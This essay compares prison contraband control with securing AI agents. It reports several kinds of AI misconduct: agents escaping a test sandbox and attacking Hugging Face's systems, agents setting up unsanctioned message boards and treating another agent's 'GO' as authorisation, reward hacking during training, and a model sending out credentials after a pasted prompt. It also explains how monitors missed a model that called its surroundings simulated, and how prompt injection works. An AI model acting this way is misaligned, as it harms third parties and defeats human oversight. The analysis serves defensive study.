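Claude Code's auto mode is a live monitor of this kind. It uses a classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, so the user doesn't have to approve each command. Anthropic reports that the classifier lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

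How good those figures are depends partly on how often the agent misbehaves. If five in 1,000 commands were overeager, the classifier would on average stop four of them and also block four harmless commands, which seems a reasonable trade-off. If only one in 10,000 were overeager, it would block about 40 harmless commands for each overeager one the agent issued.

How much false alarms matter also depends on what an alarm sets off. An agent that runs 500 harmless commands has an 87% chance of having at least one blocked. This is a minor nuisance if the agent can try another way or ask the user. But if every blocked command sent the whole transcript to a human investigator, investigators would have to read nearly all the long runs.

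Classifiers, like officers searching cells, probably tend to miss the same kinds of thing repeatedly. A misleading account of the situation that makes one action look acceptable will often make the next one look acceptable too. So having to get several harmful actions past the classifier would probably hinder an agent less than the 17% miss rate suggests. If misses were independent, the chance of missing two in a row would be about 3%, and of missing three about 0.5%.

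Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from July. The auto-mode classifier would have stopped two of them. Newer monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, would also have caught two, but missed the one involving the model Claude Mythos 5. That model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Ten more monitors of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught all three reliably, although an incident is easier to catch once it has been studied.

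A strong barrier can also interfere with monitoring. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs. When they considered using Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that keeps Claude away from the rest of the computer also keeps the security software away from Claude, so the software detects only one sealed program. To compensate, Anthropic currently lets administrators collect records of events afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

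A solid cell door holds a prisoner better than bars do, but an officer can't see through it, so it has a window or a hatch. A virtual machine similarly needs a way to observe what happens inside, and Anthropic advises other developers to plan for this early.

Reviewing logs afterwards can also miss an attack. Anthropic notes that if a prompt injection leads an agent to send data out through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

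### Models that suspect a test

Developers also test a model before release by putting it in situations where it could misbehave. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many AI monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

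A model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for signs of this in its automated audits, using tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

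The complaint in the title is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose the model behaved perfectly in those 43% of transcripts and normally in the rest. The audit would then record only 57% of the misbehaviour, and a measured rate of 1.0% would mean a true rate of about 1.8%. An error of that size would be easy to correct for. The error would be much worse if the model mainly recognised the tests of serious misbehaviour, because those tests would show almost no misbehaviour while the average still looked fine.

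Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might hold back in the real world. If so, a developer who assumes that models always behave better under observation would correct these results in the wrong direction.

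Relying on a model's account of its own beliefs is risky. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. It had gone back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

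Such reruns measure what cheema wants to know, because they change the evidence and keep everything before that point the same. Ramzan and colleagues could not make this comparison for the body scanners, because nobody can rerun a prison from 2019 without them.

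## Entry routes and the people who open them

In March 2020 many prisons lost their visitors almost overnight, which gave a rough test of what happens to contraband without them. Drugs kept arriving, though many prison managers had named visitors as the worst route in.

### How prisons rank the routes

The Urban Institute's survey asked about eight routes. For each of the 301 prisons, someone at the prison or its head office rated how much of a problem each route had been in 2018. Peterson and colleagues give the results:

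| Route | A big problem | Somewhat of a problem | Not a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 37.9% | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Items thrown or flown over the fence | 26.2% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| Prisoners returning to the prison | 22.7% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Letters and packages | 22.3% | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| Non-security staff | 8.0% | 57.9% | 34.1% |
| Security staff | 6.4% | 65.2% | 28.4% |
| Volunteers | 2.4% | 23.9% | 73.7% |
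| Vendors and contractors | 0.7% | 21.5% | 77.8% |

The order changes if we count every prison that reported any problem. Visitors still come first (88%), followed by letters (78%), but security staff are now third (72%) and the fence drops to sixth (50%). How much contraband comes over the fence depends heavily on the site. Some Florida prisons have large open yards, public roads close by and trees near the fence that give cover.

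The staff figures need particular caution because prison administrations were rating their own employees. A warden who calls officers a big problem is more or less admitting to poor recruitment or supervision, so wardens have a reason to blame visitors instead. Even an honest warden could underestimate smuggling by staff if officers search visitors carefully but barely search each other, since they would catch some visitors and hardly any staff.

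The survey also asked how much of a problem each route was, which is different from how much contraband came through it. A visitor may bring in one small packet a month, but an officer can bring in a package on every shift.

### A year without visitors

Within two weeks in March 2020, the Texas prison system limited letters to plain white paper and a few photographs, then stopped all visits because of the pandemic. The Texas Tribune's *Texas prisons stopped in-person visits and limited mail. Drugs got in anyway* (2021) reports that officers found drugs in common areas 2,301 times in 2019 and 2,297 times in 2020. The number of prisoners fell by about 16% meanwhile, so finds per prisoner rose by up to 19%. The number of prisoners disciplined for drugs rose by 18%.

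If visitors had been bringing in 40% of the drugs and nobody had replaced them, finds should have fallen by about 30% over the year, since visits stopped in mid-March. But the figures don't rule out families as a source, as John Whitmire, a state senator, concluded they did. The figures would look the same if families had supplied a good share of the drugs and someone else had then replaced them.

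During the pandemic, Texas closed the visitors' route into its prisons but left the staff route more open than before. Previously, an officer at a prison on the Gulf Coast had to take off her shoes, walk through a metal detector and be patted down on her way in. The searches stopped in 2020, partly to avoid infection and partly because the prisons were short of people to do them. More than a dozen people who had lived or worked in Texas prisons said employees were the main source of contraband. Some of them were officers, who had little reason to say so if it wasn't true.

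The prison system disagreed, pointing out that fewer prisoners were failing random drug tests and that staff and dogs were stopping more suspicious mail. The drop in failed tests is real evidence for its view, although such a drop can mislead, as it did in England during the Spice years.

England and Wales also had long periods without social visits. HMPPS (2021) recorded 6% fewer drug finds in the year to March 2021 than in the year before, but the prison population had fallen by 5%, so the rate per prisoner hardly changed. Phone finds fell by 25% and weapon finds by 36%. Prisoners make most of their weapons from things already in the prison, so a lack of visitors can't explain much of the fall in weapon finds. Prisoners spent longer locked in their cells and staff may have searched less, in which case a steady number of drug finds could mean that more drugs were getting in. HMPPS warns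 that the restrictions limit any comparison between the two years.

In Florida, another of the surveyed states, drugs also kept entering prisons during the ban on visits, while seizures of alcohol and weapons fell, according to *Visitor ban in Florida prisons debunked drug contraband theory*, NCJA's summary of newspaper reporting.

None of these systems kept some of its prisons open to visitors for comparison, so we can't estimate what share of contraband used to come in through visitors. Their experience does show that closing the visitors' route achieves little while another route has spare capacity. The share displaced, as defined in the displacement formula, may have been close to one.

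### Letters without the paper

Sellers can dissolve synthetic cannabinoids, such as K2 or Spice, and soak them into paper. A soaked birthday card is only slightly stiff, so mailroom officers can't spot it as they would a brick of cocaine. Texas therefore banned shop-bought cards, children's artwork, glitter and glue. Florida went further and began scanning ordinary letters and giving prisoners only digital copies. This is affordance removal again, since prisoners can still read their letters but don't receive the paper that could carry a drug.

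Tighter mail controls should work against drug-soaked paper, but there is little evidence of how much difference they make. In 2019, before its new rules, Texas flagged about 3,500 letters a month as suspicious, or 0.5% of the mail. Stickers and perfume counted as suspicious too, so nobody knows how many of these letters contained drugs. A senior Texas official told campaigners that the rules had reduced the flow of contraband but that the numbers were too sensitive to share. When Filter asked for figures for its article *Extreme and Detrimental*, a spokesman for the same prison system replied that the pandemic had left no comparable numbers. In Florida, the Miami Herald found it hard to tell what scanning had achieved.

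In January 2021, nearly a year after the Texas rules began, officers locked down and searched the entire Stiles Unit in Beaumont. They found jars of alcohol, bags of pills and 74 phones, all too large to fit in a greeting card. The prison system removed 15 employees over the incident, 12 of them guards.

Some smugglers also adapted by posing as lawyers, since prisons may not inspect legal mail in the same way as other mail. As with the boxes of legal papers, prisoners need the exemption for good reasons, but other people could exploit it by copying the label.

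Texas has since tried harsher measures. A prisoner writing for the Prison Journalism Project (2026) describes 15-day lockdowns, which began in five maximum-security prisons in January 2025 and spread to others that April. If one person breaks the rules on drugs, everybody in the living area loses visits, phone calls to family, lessons and the shop. Confirmed drug-related deaths in the state's prisons and jails rose from four in 2020 to at least 131 in 2025, according to the San Antonio Current. (Stronger drugs and better post-mortem testing could account for some of the rise, and visits resumed in 2021, so it doesn't point to any one route.)

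### Searching the staff

In 2003 the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General told the Federal Bureau of Prisons to start searching its own staff. The office's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contraband Interdiction Efforts* (2016) reports that the Bureau negotiated with the officers' union for ten years before introducing a search policy in 2013. The union then complained that parts of the policy had not been fully negotiated, and won. The Bureau withdrew the policy in June 2015 and reinstated it, almost unchanged, in March 2016.

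Under this policy, all staff pass through a metal detector and put their bags through an X-ray machine. Metal detectors don't find tobacco or drugs, so the policy also allows random pat searches, but it doesn't set how often they must happen. Between January and September 2014, 109 prisons held 434 random search sessions over an estimated 89,271 shifts, or about one session every 206 shifts. High-security prisons held the fewest sessions per prison. Searching one person takes about two minutes, so one officer could search about 19 people in a typical 38-minute session. At least one session lasted only a minute.

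An officer who works five shifts a week would encounter a session about every 41 weeks, so one who smuggled once a week could expect to make about 41 trips between sessions. At $1,000 a trip, the usual price according to one Texas prisoner, the officer would earn about $41,000.

Staff caught at the metal detector or X-ray machine often faced no penalty either. The policy generally let them take a detected item back to their cars, and five of the seven prisons that the inspectors asked or visited did so. One lobby officer gave colleagues three chances to clear the machines. If a detector catches a package four times out of five, and the owner can put it in the car and try again the next day, the package gets in on the fifth try on average, so the detector only delays it by four days. Some state prisons have a better rule, called a point of no return. Staff can declare anything they forgot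 to leave behind before screening starts, but after that officers record whatever they find.

The union argued that few staff smuggle and that random searches harass the rest. The figures give the first point some support. Investigators confirmed contraband cases involving 134 staff over two years, fewer than 1% of about 40,000. But a very small number of smugglers could supply a prison. An officer who brings in one phone a week brings in 52 a year, and the average prison in the Urban Institute survey recorded only 31 phone finds.

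The managers the inspectors interviewed had not found any contraband through random pat searches alone, but there were too few searches to conclude much from that. Most of the managers still thought the searches deterred people, as did officials in four states that search staff at random, though deterrence is hard to observe and people can easily believe in it without evidence.

Five years later, the same office reviewed video recordings from another federal prison while investigating smuggling there. In *Notification of Urgent Security Concerns Involving Staff Entering BOP Facilities*, Horowitz (2021) reports that night-shift staff carried their belongings around the metal detector and nobody searched them. The rules made no exception for nights, but few people were on duty.

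### How an officer becomes a smuggler

Most officers never smuggle anything, and those who do may not have planned to. Smuggling can begin with a small favour, as when a receptionist still on probation at one federal prison accepted forbidden food from a prisoner's visitor. Tobacco is even easier to start with, because federal staff may carry a "reasonable" amount for their own use and nobody has defined "reasonable". Officials told the inspectors that staff could make as much from tobacco as from drugs, with little risk of prosecution.

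Someone then offers the officer money. One Texas prisoner told The Texas Tribune that the usual opening was "are you interested in making a little extra money?" Phones sold for $800 to $1,500 inside. An officer who brought in three packages a month could make an extra $3,000, or $36,000 a year, about the same as the starting salary.

Staff may smuggle out of affection for a prisoner rather than for money, and an officer in love may not think of the first delivery as smuggling. Peterson and colleagues list inappropriate relationships, along with bribes and coercion, among the ways staff become involved. A relationship led to some of the staff help in the 2015 escape from Clinton prison in New York.

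After that delivery, the prisoner can threaten the officer much more easily, because one report from the prisoner can end the officer's career. Officers who refuse to take part can be in danger too. In 2013 gunmen killed a federal officer in Puerto Rico who had been investigating phone smuggling, and authorities believe prisoners were involved.

Other officers let contraband through because they are tired. For much of 2020 Texas was more than 5,000 officers short, and about half the posts at several prisons were empty. A federal lobby officer told the inspectors that his main job was to get staff through the search point as quickly and efficiently as possible. An officer with that priority makes smuggling easier even if he takes no bribes.

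Not every case includes all of these steps, but managers can interrupt the sequence at several points. Peterson and colleagues link staff smuggling to factors including low pay, high turnover and weak supervision, so individual officers' character is only part of the explanation.

### Drones and phone signals

A smuggler with a drone doesn't need help from anyone at the gate. Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, about four a day and 13% fewer than the year before (HMPPS, 2026). Drug finds rose by 1% to 26,630, the most in the published series, while phone finds fell by 2% to 11,916. If fewer drones really came, smugglers seem to have got drugs in by other routes. But staff must see a drone for it to count, and several seen together count as one incident. HMPPS also warns that changes in the total may reflect how carefully staff report.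 The Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026) announced further action in September.

The United States has no equivalent national count. In June 2026 prosecutors charged 12 people with conspiring to fly contraband into ten federal prisons, according to ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). Texas officers intercepted one drone package that held ten phones, charging cords, pills, tobacco, a folding knife and 46 grams of methamphetamine. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has tried heat-sensing equipment along a prison's perimeter and credited it with 26 arrests and 60 intercepted phones.

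Phones matter more than most contraband because prisoners use them to arrange further deliveries. The Bureau recovered 3,506 phones in the 2012 financial year and 2,362 in 2014. Its totals vary depending on who keeps the count. One set of records lists 8,728 phones for the 2012 to 2014 financial years, while another, which covers only phones that staff linked to an investigation of a prisoner, lists 5,734.

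Prisons can also block calls from the contraband phones that get in. A managed access system sets up a small private phone network inside the prison. Every phone in range connects to it, and the system puts through only the calls from approved phones. The Bureau found that it cost about $1 million per prison, missed some calls, and its coverage extended beyond the prison's boundaries. In 2018, only 5.6% of the prisons in the Urban Institute survey used one.

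A jammer is cruder because it drowns out phone signals with radio noise, including those of staff and neighbours if the noise reaches them. Bosch (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons* that in November the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio in the United States, approved jammers for state and local prisons. A prison that wants one must test for harmful interference and notify nearby communities. The decision did not address federal prisons.

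Whether any of this reduces harm is still mostly a guess. Many prisons use the technology, but there has been little research on whether it works, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary of another Urban Institute report (NCJA). In principle, blocking calls would work whether a phone came by drone, visitor or officer, and prisoners would have no reason to pay a guard $1,000 to bring one in. Similarly, an egress proxy can stop a message from leaving a sandbox no matter how the instruction to send it arrived.

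### What an agent reads

Some harmful material reaches an agent through content, without anyone deciding to let that particular item in. Prompt injection is the main example. A company may find no malware in the software that connects an agent to GitHub, but that software fetches files written by strangers, and one of them may contain instructions to the agent. Anthropic distinguishes auditing a connector from auditing the data it fetches.

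Software packages carry both risks, since an agent may run a package's code and also read its text. Developers have good ways to check the code, such as reading it, insisting on the exact version they reviewed, and using a digital signature to confirm who published it. But these checks don't show whether the package's instructions will mislead a model. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can also change it after the developer has approved it, much as a visitor with a clean record can later bring in contraband.

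Many agents save notes, settings and unfinished work and load them at the start of the next session. An injection that gets into these files acts again each time they are loaded, so the attacker has to succeed only once. If nothing were saved, deleting the container at the end of the session would remove the injection.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code with the same basic cause. The program read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project, so hostile settings could make it run code before the user had a chance to refuse. Anthropic changed the program to ask first. A prison would have the same problem if it delivered parcels to the cells before the mailroom inspected them.

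### What people let through

Other harmful actions go ahead because a person approves them. When Claude Code launched, it asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests and, according to Anthropic, paid less attention to each one the more they saw. The company noticed this "approval fatigue" within weeks.

Nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of it, and the 93% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Measuring fatigue would require mixing harmful requests in with the real ones and counting how many were approved early and late in the day. Anthropic found that experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be less careful, or they may have worked out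 that watching the whole job is a better use of their attention than judging every step.

Users have different reasons for approving an agent's requests than prison guards have for letting contraband in. The agent can't pay anybody, but it can finish the user's work, and each refusal delays that. Users may also be unable to see what they are approving. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) broke into two commercial agent systems in authorised tests. They concluded in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that approval is not a reliable barrier, because a reviewer may not see everything the agent reads.

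In the February 2026 exercise, the researcher asked an employee for a small favour, emailing something like "can you run this for me?" with a prompt ready to paste. Claude sent off cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was only helping a colleague, and was neither corrupt nor worn down by requests. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same as Claude.

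(The 25 runs repeated one prompt that one employee had accepted. They show that Claude followed that prompt very reliably, but not how many employees would fall for such an email.)

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. Previously a person had to paste the prompt, but now it could reach an agent as ordinary content. The team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. The two kinds of route are therefore less separate than they look, because an agent may later read whatever people write down.

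### Which remedies carry over

Searching everyone who enters a prison takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, one officer would need more than three hours to search 100 colleagues at the start of a shift, and the colleagues would resent it. Software can inspect every file and tool result before the model reads it, with some delay but without needing a union's agreement. Anthropic says that a small, fast model can do the inspecting. Universal searching therefore transfers well to AI systems, provided that developers make no exceptions. They may be tempted to exempt their own agents, much as the Federal Bureau of Prisons gave its own staff the benefit of the doubt. For instance, they might trust a second agent's summary more than the web page it summarises. If the page misled the second agent, the summary will repeat the error in a form that is trusted more.

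Mail scanning has no easy equivalent for AI agents. It keeps out the paper and delivers the words, but a prompt injection consists of words, so it would get through. A second agent can read a hostile page and pass on only a few facts, such as a date and a price. This helps when the job needs only those facts, but not when the first agent has to read the whole document.

A prison's point of no return is easy to copy in an AI system. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 far more often with 100 attempts than with one. A system that blocks a bad request and then carries on lets the attacker try again, like a visitor who can go back to the car park and return. It could record refusals and pause the session after several, although a pause would also interrupt honest work whenever the detector was wrong.

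Two-person approval suits rare and serious decisions, such as giving an agent access to a live system. Suppose a tired reviewer misses half of all harmful requests. Two such reviewers who judge independently would together miss only a quarter. If the second tends to approve whatever the first approved, they will still miss nearly half, despite the extra reviewer. In the February exercise, a second reader might well have asked why a routine task needed a file of passwords. But nobody would want to find a colleague for each of Claude Code's ordinary requests, and anyone who had to would soon stop reading the requests. In prisons, two officers can also be in the scheme together, as the removal of 12 guards from the Stiles Unit suggests.

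Rotating officers is meant to break up relationships before they lead to contraband deliveries. At six of the seven federal prisons the inspectors visited, officers bid for the lobby post by seniority, normally for 90 days, and they can bid again. There is less reason to rotate the people who supervise agents, because most agents don't spend months winning over one user, and a newcomer would know less about what normal work looks like. It makes more sense for developers to start each session with a clean container, clear or inspect the agent's saved memory, and issue keys that expire, as Claude Cowork does with its session tokens. They should also make old approvals expire, since a user who clicked "always allow" in March may have forgotten about it by June.

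Giving each guard fewer decisions is probably the most useful remedy, and it is much easier for developers than for prisons. Texas would have needed thousands more officers, whereas Claude Code needed only a sandbox to cut permission requests by 84%. A user who used to see 100 requests a day would see 16 and have more time for each, but this helps only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter and the user can understand them. Claude Cowork's users are mostly office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge code. An administrator sets the limits for them instead, and can do it once, before any job is waiting for an answer.

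## Reducing the reasons to break the rules

Gate searches, mail scanning and allowlists make rules harder to break but do little to reduce people's reasons for breaking them. Several people who have studied prisons closely think that even thorough restrictions can't keep order on their own.

### Why guards bargain

The sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey for *The Society of Captives* (1958) and found that its guards bargained with prisoners all the time, even though guards in such prisons formally have almost total power. They bring the charge when a prisoner breaks a rule, their colleagues decide it, and the state backs them with its courts and armed force.

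Sykes put this down to the prison's circumstances rather than to weak guards. Prisoners accepted that the guards were in charge but felt no moral duty to obey them. The prison depended on prisoners to cook and clean every day, and force is a clumsy way to get people to do that. Punishments added little to an already harsh life, and the rewards were feeble. A guard who wanted a quiet shift therefore had to bargain for it, usually by ignoring small offences in return for cooperation on bigger things. Guards also became friendly with the men they saw every day and handed some of their duties to prisoners they trusted. In a close reading of the book, Ashley Rubin points out that Sykes described four kinds of power and thought the prison's circumstances limited all but one.

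Contraband can become part of the bargain that keeps order in a prison. *Inmate Economy* (Kalinich, 1980) drew on interviews with 207 prisoners, 49 staff and 27 former prisoners at a maximum-security prison in Michigan. *Contraband* (Kalinich and Stojkovic, 1985) later linked the illegal market to stability, because the market gives some prisoners power that others accept as legitimate. Contraband traders also have a lot to lose from a lockdown, so they have a reason to keep things calm.

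A second paper, *Prison Contraband Systems* (Kalinich and Stojkovic, 1987), explains how a crackdown could backfire. When prices in the Michigan prison rose, prisoners did not cut their purchases in proportion. Suppose they buy 100 packets of a drug a month at $10 each, and stricter searches double the price but reduce sales only to 80. The buyers then have to find $1,600 a month instead of $1,000. Some will steal or extort the extra money, and sellers may fight over territory as the market changes. Kalinich and Stojkovic suggest that managers concentrate on the most dangerous items, consider what prisoners would use instead, and offer more opportunities in the prison's legal economy.

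The data cover the types, prices and availability of contraband in one prison, so the extra thefts and fights are a prediction from economic theory. A stable market can also be harmful, since prisoners can die of overdoses even when everybody pays their debts.

Someone has to make sure buyers pay, since a seller of illegal drugs can't sue. In *The Social Order of the Underworld*, Skarbek describes gangs that regulate the black market and settle disputes, often under elaborate written constitutions. *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* explains that if a gang is responsible for its members' debts, a seller can give credit to a member he has never met, and the gang has a reason to discipline members who don't pay.

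Not every prison has gangs like these. Skarbek (2016) argues in *Covenants without the Sword* that prisoners create their own institutions where the official ones are insufficient, and that the size and make-up of the population affect which kind they create. Where everyone knows everyone, ostracism may be enough to keep order. In Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek says guards hold the perimeter, try to keep contraband out and put down large disturbances, but don't supply all the governance that prisoners need. If so, prisoners will still need someone to settle debts after a prison transfers a gang's leaders.

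### Stricter prisons are not reliably calmer

In the late 1980s, researchers spent thousands of hours in Albany and Long Lartin, two English maximum-security prisons that kept order in different ways. The prisons differed in how much free time prisoners had in the evening, how freely they could move about and visit each other's cells, and what access they had to toilets at night. Albany was stricter. *Situational and Social Approaches to the Prevention of Disorder in Long-Term Prisons* (Bottoms, Hay and Sparks, 1990) calls Albany's approach situational because it worked mainly by reducing opportunities to break the rules, as most of the measures in earlier sections do. Long Lartin made more use of a social approach, which tries to influence prisoners' behaviour through their relationships and habits.

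Bottoms and colleagues concluded that long-term prisons need at least some of the social approach. They also found that this approach gives prisoners more opportunities to cause harm, because it gives them more freedom. Under the strict approach, the more a regime restricts prisoners personally, the more it threatens their belief that the staff's authority is legitimate. The two prisons had different histories and reputations, so the comparison is more useful for showing how each approach works than for measuring which one prevents more violence.

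A supermax prison takes the strict approach nearly as far as it can go. It holds the prisoners whom officials consider most disruptive and allows them very little movement or contact with anyone. In theory, this should make the rest of the system safer by removing violent people and frightening others into behaving. Briggs, Sundt and Castellano (2003), in *Effect of Supermaximum Security Prisons on Aggregate Levels of Institutional Violence*, tested the theory in Arizona, Illinois and Minnesota. They tracked violence across each state's prisons to see whether it changed when the supermax opened. They also tracked Utah to check whether a wider trend explained any change.

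Opening a supermax did not reduce violence between prisoners in any of the three states, and one finding was a temporary rise in assaults on staff. In Illinois, however, the use of lockdowns fell abruptly and permanently across the prison system after the supermax opened, which matters to thousands of prisoners who will never be held in one. Illinois was also cracking down on disorder in other ways at around the same time, so the supermax may not be the only cause.

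California came closer to a proper experiment. Between November 1998 and April 1999, it classified new prisoners under both an old system and a new one, then used one result or the other depending on whether the prisoner's identification number was odd or even. For 561 of them, the result was Level I, the lowest security level, under the old system and Level III under the new one. By chance, 297 of these prisoners went to Level I prisons and 264 to Level III. Over the next two years, the two groups misbehaved at similar rates.

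*Safety in prison* (McGuire, 2026), a review for the UK Ministry of Justice, describes a later Californian study of more than 60,000 prisoners. The study compared prisoners who scored just above or just below the cut-off for a higher security level, and it also found that the higher level had no effect on serious rule violations. Its author cautioned that officers may enforce the rules differently in different prisons. Offences that officers overlook to keep a wing calm, as Sykes's guards did, don't appear in the data.

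Most studies of segregation, in which a prison isolates someone as a punishment or for control, have found that it has no link with misconduct or is associated with more of it. *Did Changes to Disciplinary Segregation Policy Affect Rates of Institutional Misconduct?* lists ten such studies and two exceptions. The studies that found more misconduct are hard to interpret because prisons segregate people who were already causing trouble.

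Every prison in these studies had walls, locks and searches, so the results don't show that prisons could do without restrictions. They concern the effect of adding more, and they give little reason to expect that making an already strict prison stricter will reduce violence.

### Fair treatment and treatment programmes

If extra restrictions add little, the alternative is to give prisoners fewer reasons to cause trouble. McGuire's review covers 51 studies of prison violence, 29 of them from the United States, and several tested ways of doing this:

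| What the study looked at | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking-skills course for high-risk prisoners | Randomised trial | Fewer violent offences six months later, but no effect on general misconduct |
| How staff handled complaints | 114 US federal prisons over eight years | More violence when staff answered late or rejected more complaints |
| Relationships with staff, and fair procedures | 240 Dutch prison units | Less misconduct among prisoners who reported better treatment |
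| Treatment programmes, including drug treatment | 487 US state prisons at three points in time | Generally less violence between prisoners |
| Vocational and prison-industry programmes | The same 487 prisons | More assaults between prisoners |
| "Thinking for a Change", a course in Ohio | Comparison of matched prisoners | Non-participants 1.3 times more likely to be violent than those who started, and 1.7 times more likely than those who finished |

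Most of these results have more than one explanation. Late answers to complaints could be a consequence of violence as well as a cause, because a violent month keeps staff busy. The study of federal prisons also linked late answers to violence in the following month, which is harder to explain this way, though a violent period can last longer than a month. In Ohio, the researchers matched prisoners on recorded characteristics, but those who finish a course are probably also those who had decided to stay out of trouble. A prison that offers drug treatment may have more money and staff for everything else.

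The randomised trial avoids these problems, and it found a significant improvement in only one of the outcomes it measured. Vocational programmes may have been linked to more assaults because workshops bring more prisoners together, a drawback Bottoms and colleagues described.

Another study in the review found more violence where prisoners saw their prison as coercive, but did not find less violence where they felt supported. So the evidence that harshness increases violence is somewhat stronger than the evidence that support reduces it. McGuire found no single measure that solves the problem and recommends combining several, particularly consistent rules, respectful communication and enough staff.

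### Tasks that nobody could finish

An AI agent can have something like a reason to leave its sandbox, even though it has no drug habit or grudge against an officer. OpenAI investigated this after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built the test suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed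 there were among those 198.

If the agents had discussed 100 tasks, they would have discussed 93 of the 198 that no model had solved (47%) and seven of the 700 that some model had solved (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of that difference is probably due to time. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early. If impossible tasks are the problem, developers should screen them out. If long runs are the problem, a time limit would help even when the task is merely hard.

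In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) separately examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. The agents had also worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaw. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

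The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's own version checked only the flag, so agents that had held the right answer for days kept attacking another company, which did not improve their scores. Explaining the scoring to them would have removed this motive, but it would also have shown every agent that a fake solution would pass.

OpenAI had also set impossible tasks by accident during training. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. It kept at the task for a long time, then tried to get online by attacking the server that supplied software packages. A few days later another agent, whose task was missing a file, left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. This was the first post on the original message board.

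OpenAI found that this sort of probing was especially common when tools or internet access that an agent expected were missing or broken. So removing access from a sandbox can give an agent more reason to try to get around its restrictions. If a developer cuts off the internet but leaves in a task that needs it, the agent still has the goal but no legitimate way to reach it. The developer should either remove the task too or supply whatever the task needs from the internet.

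### What training had rewarded

Most agents that fail at a task don't attack another company, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. Another part of the explanation is how OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

A grader that rewards a result without checking how the agent got it can give the agent a reason to break the rules. One agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden original, copied that into its answer and earned a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the page offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded this too.

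OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that such probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. It says this increase may have contributed to the incident. That is a reasonable reading, but to show that the rewards were responsible, the company would have to train a similar model without them and compare the two.

The guards Sykes studied had a similar problem. They wanted quiet wings and overlooked offences in exchange, so prisoners learned which rules they could break. OpenAI wanted completed tasks and unintentionally rewarded agents for some that they had completed by going outside the limits set for them.

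The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI trains its models to work in groups using an official collaboration tool, and it believes some of them generalised from this to improvising their own channels. On the message board, one agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

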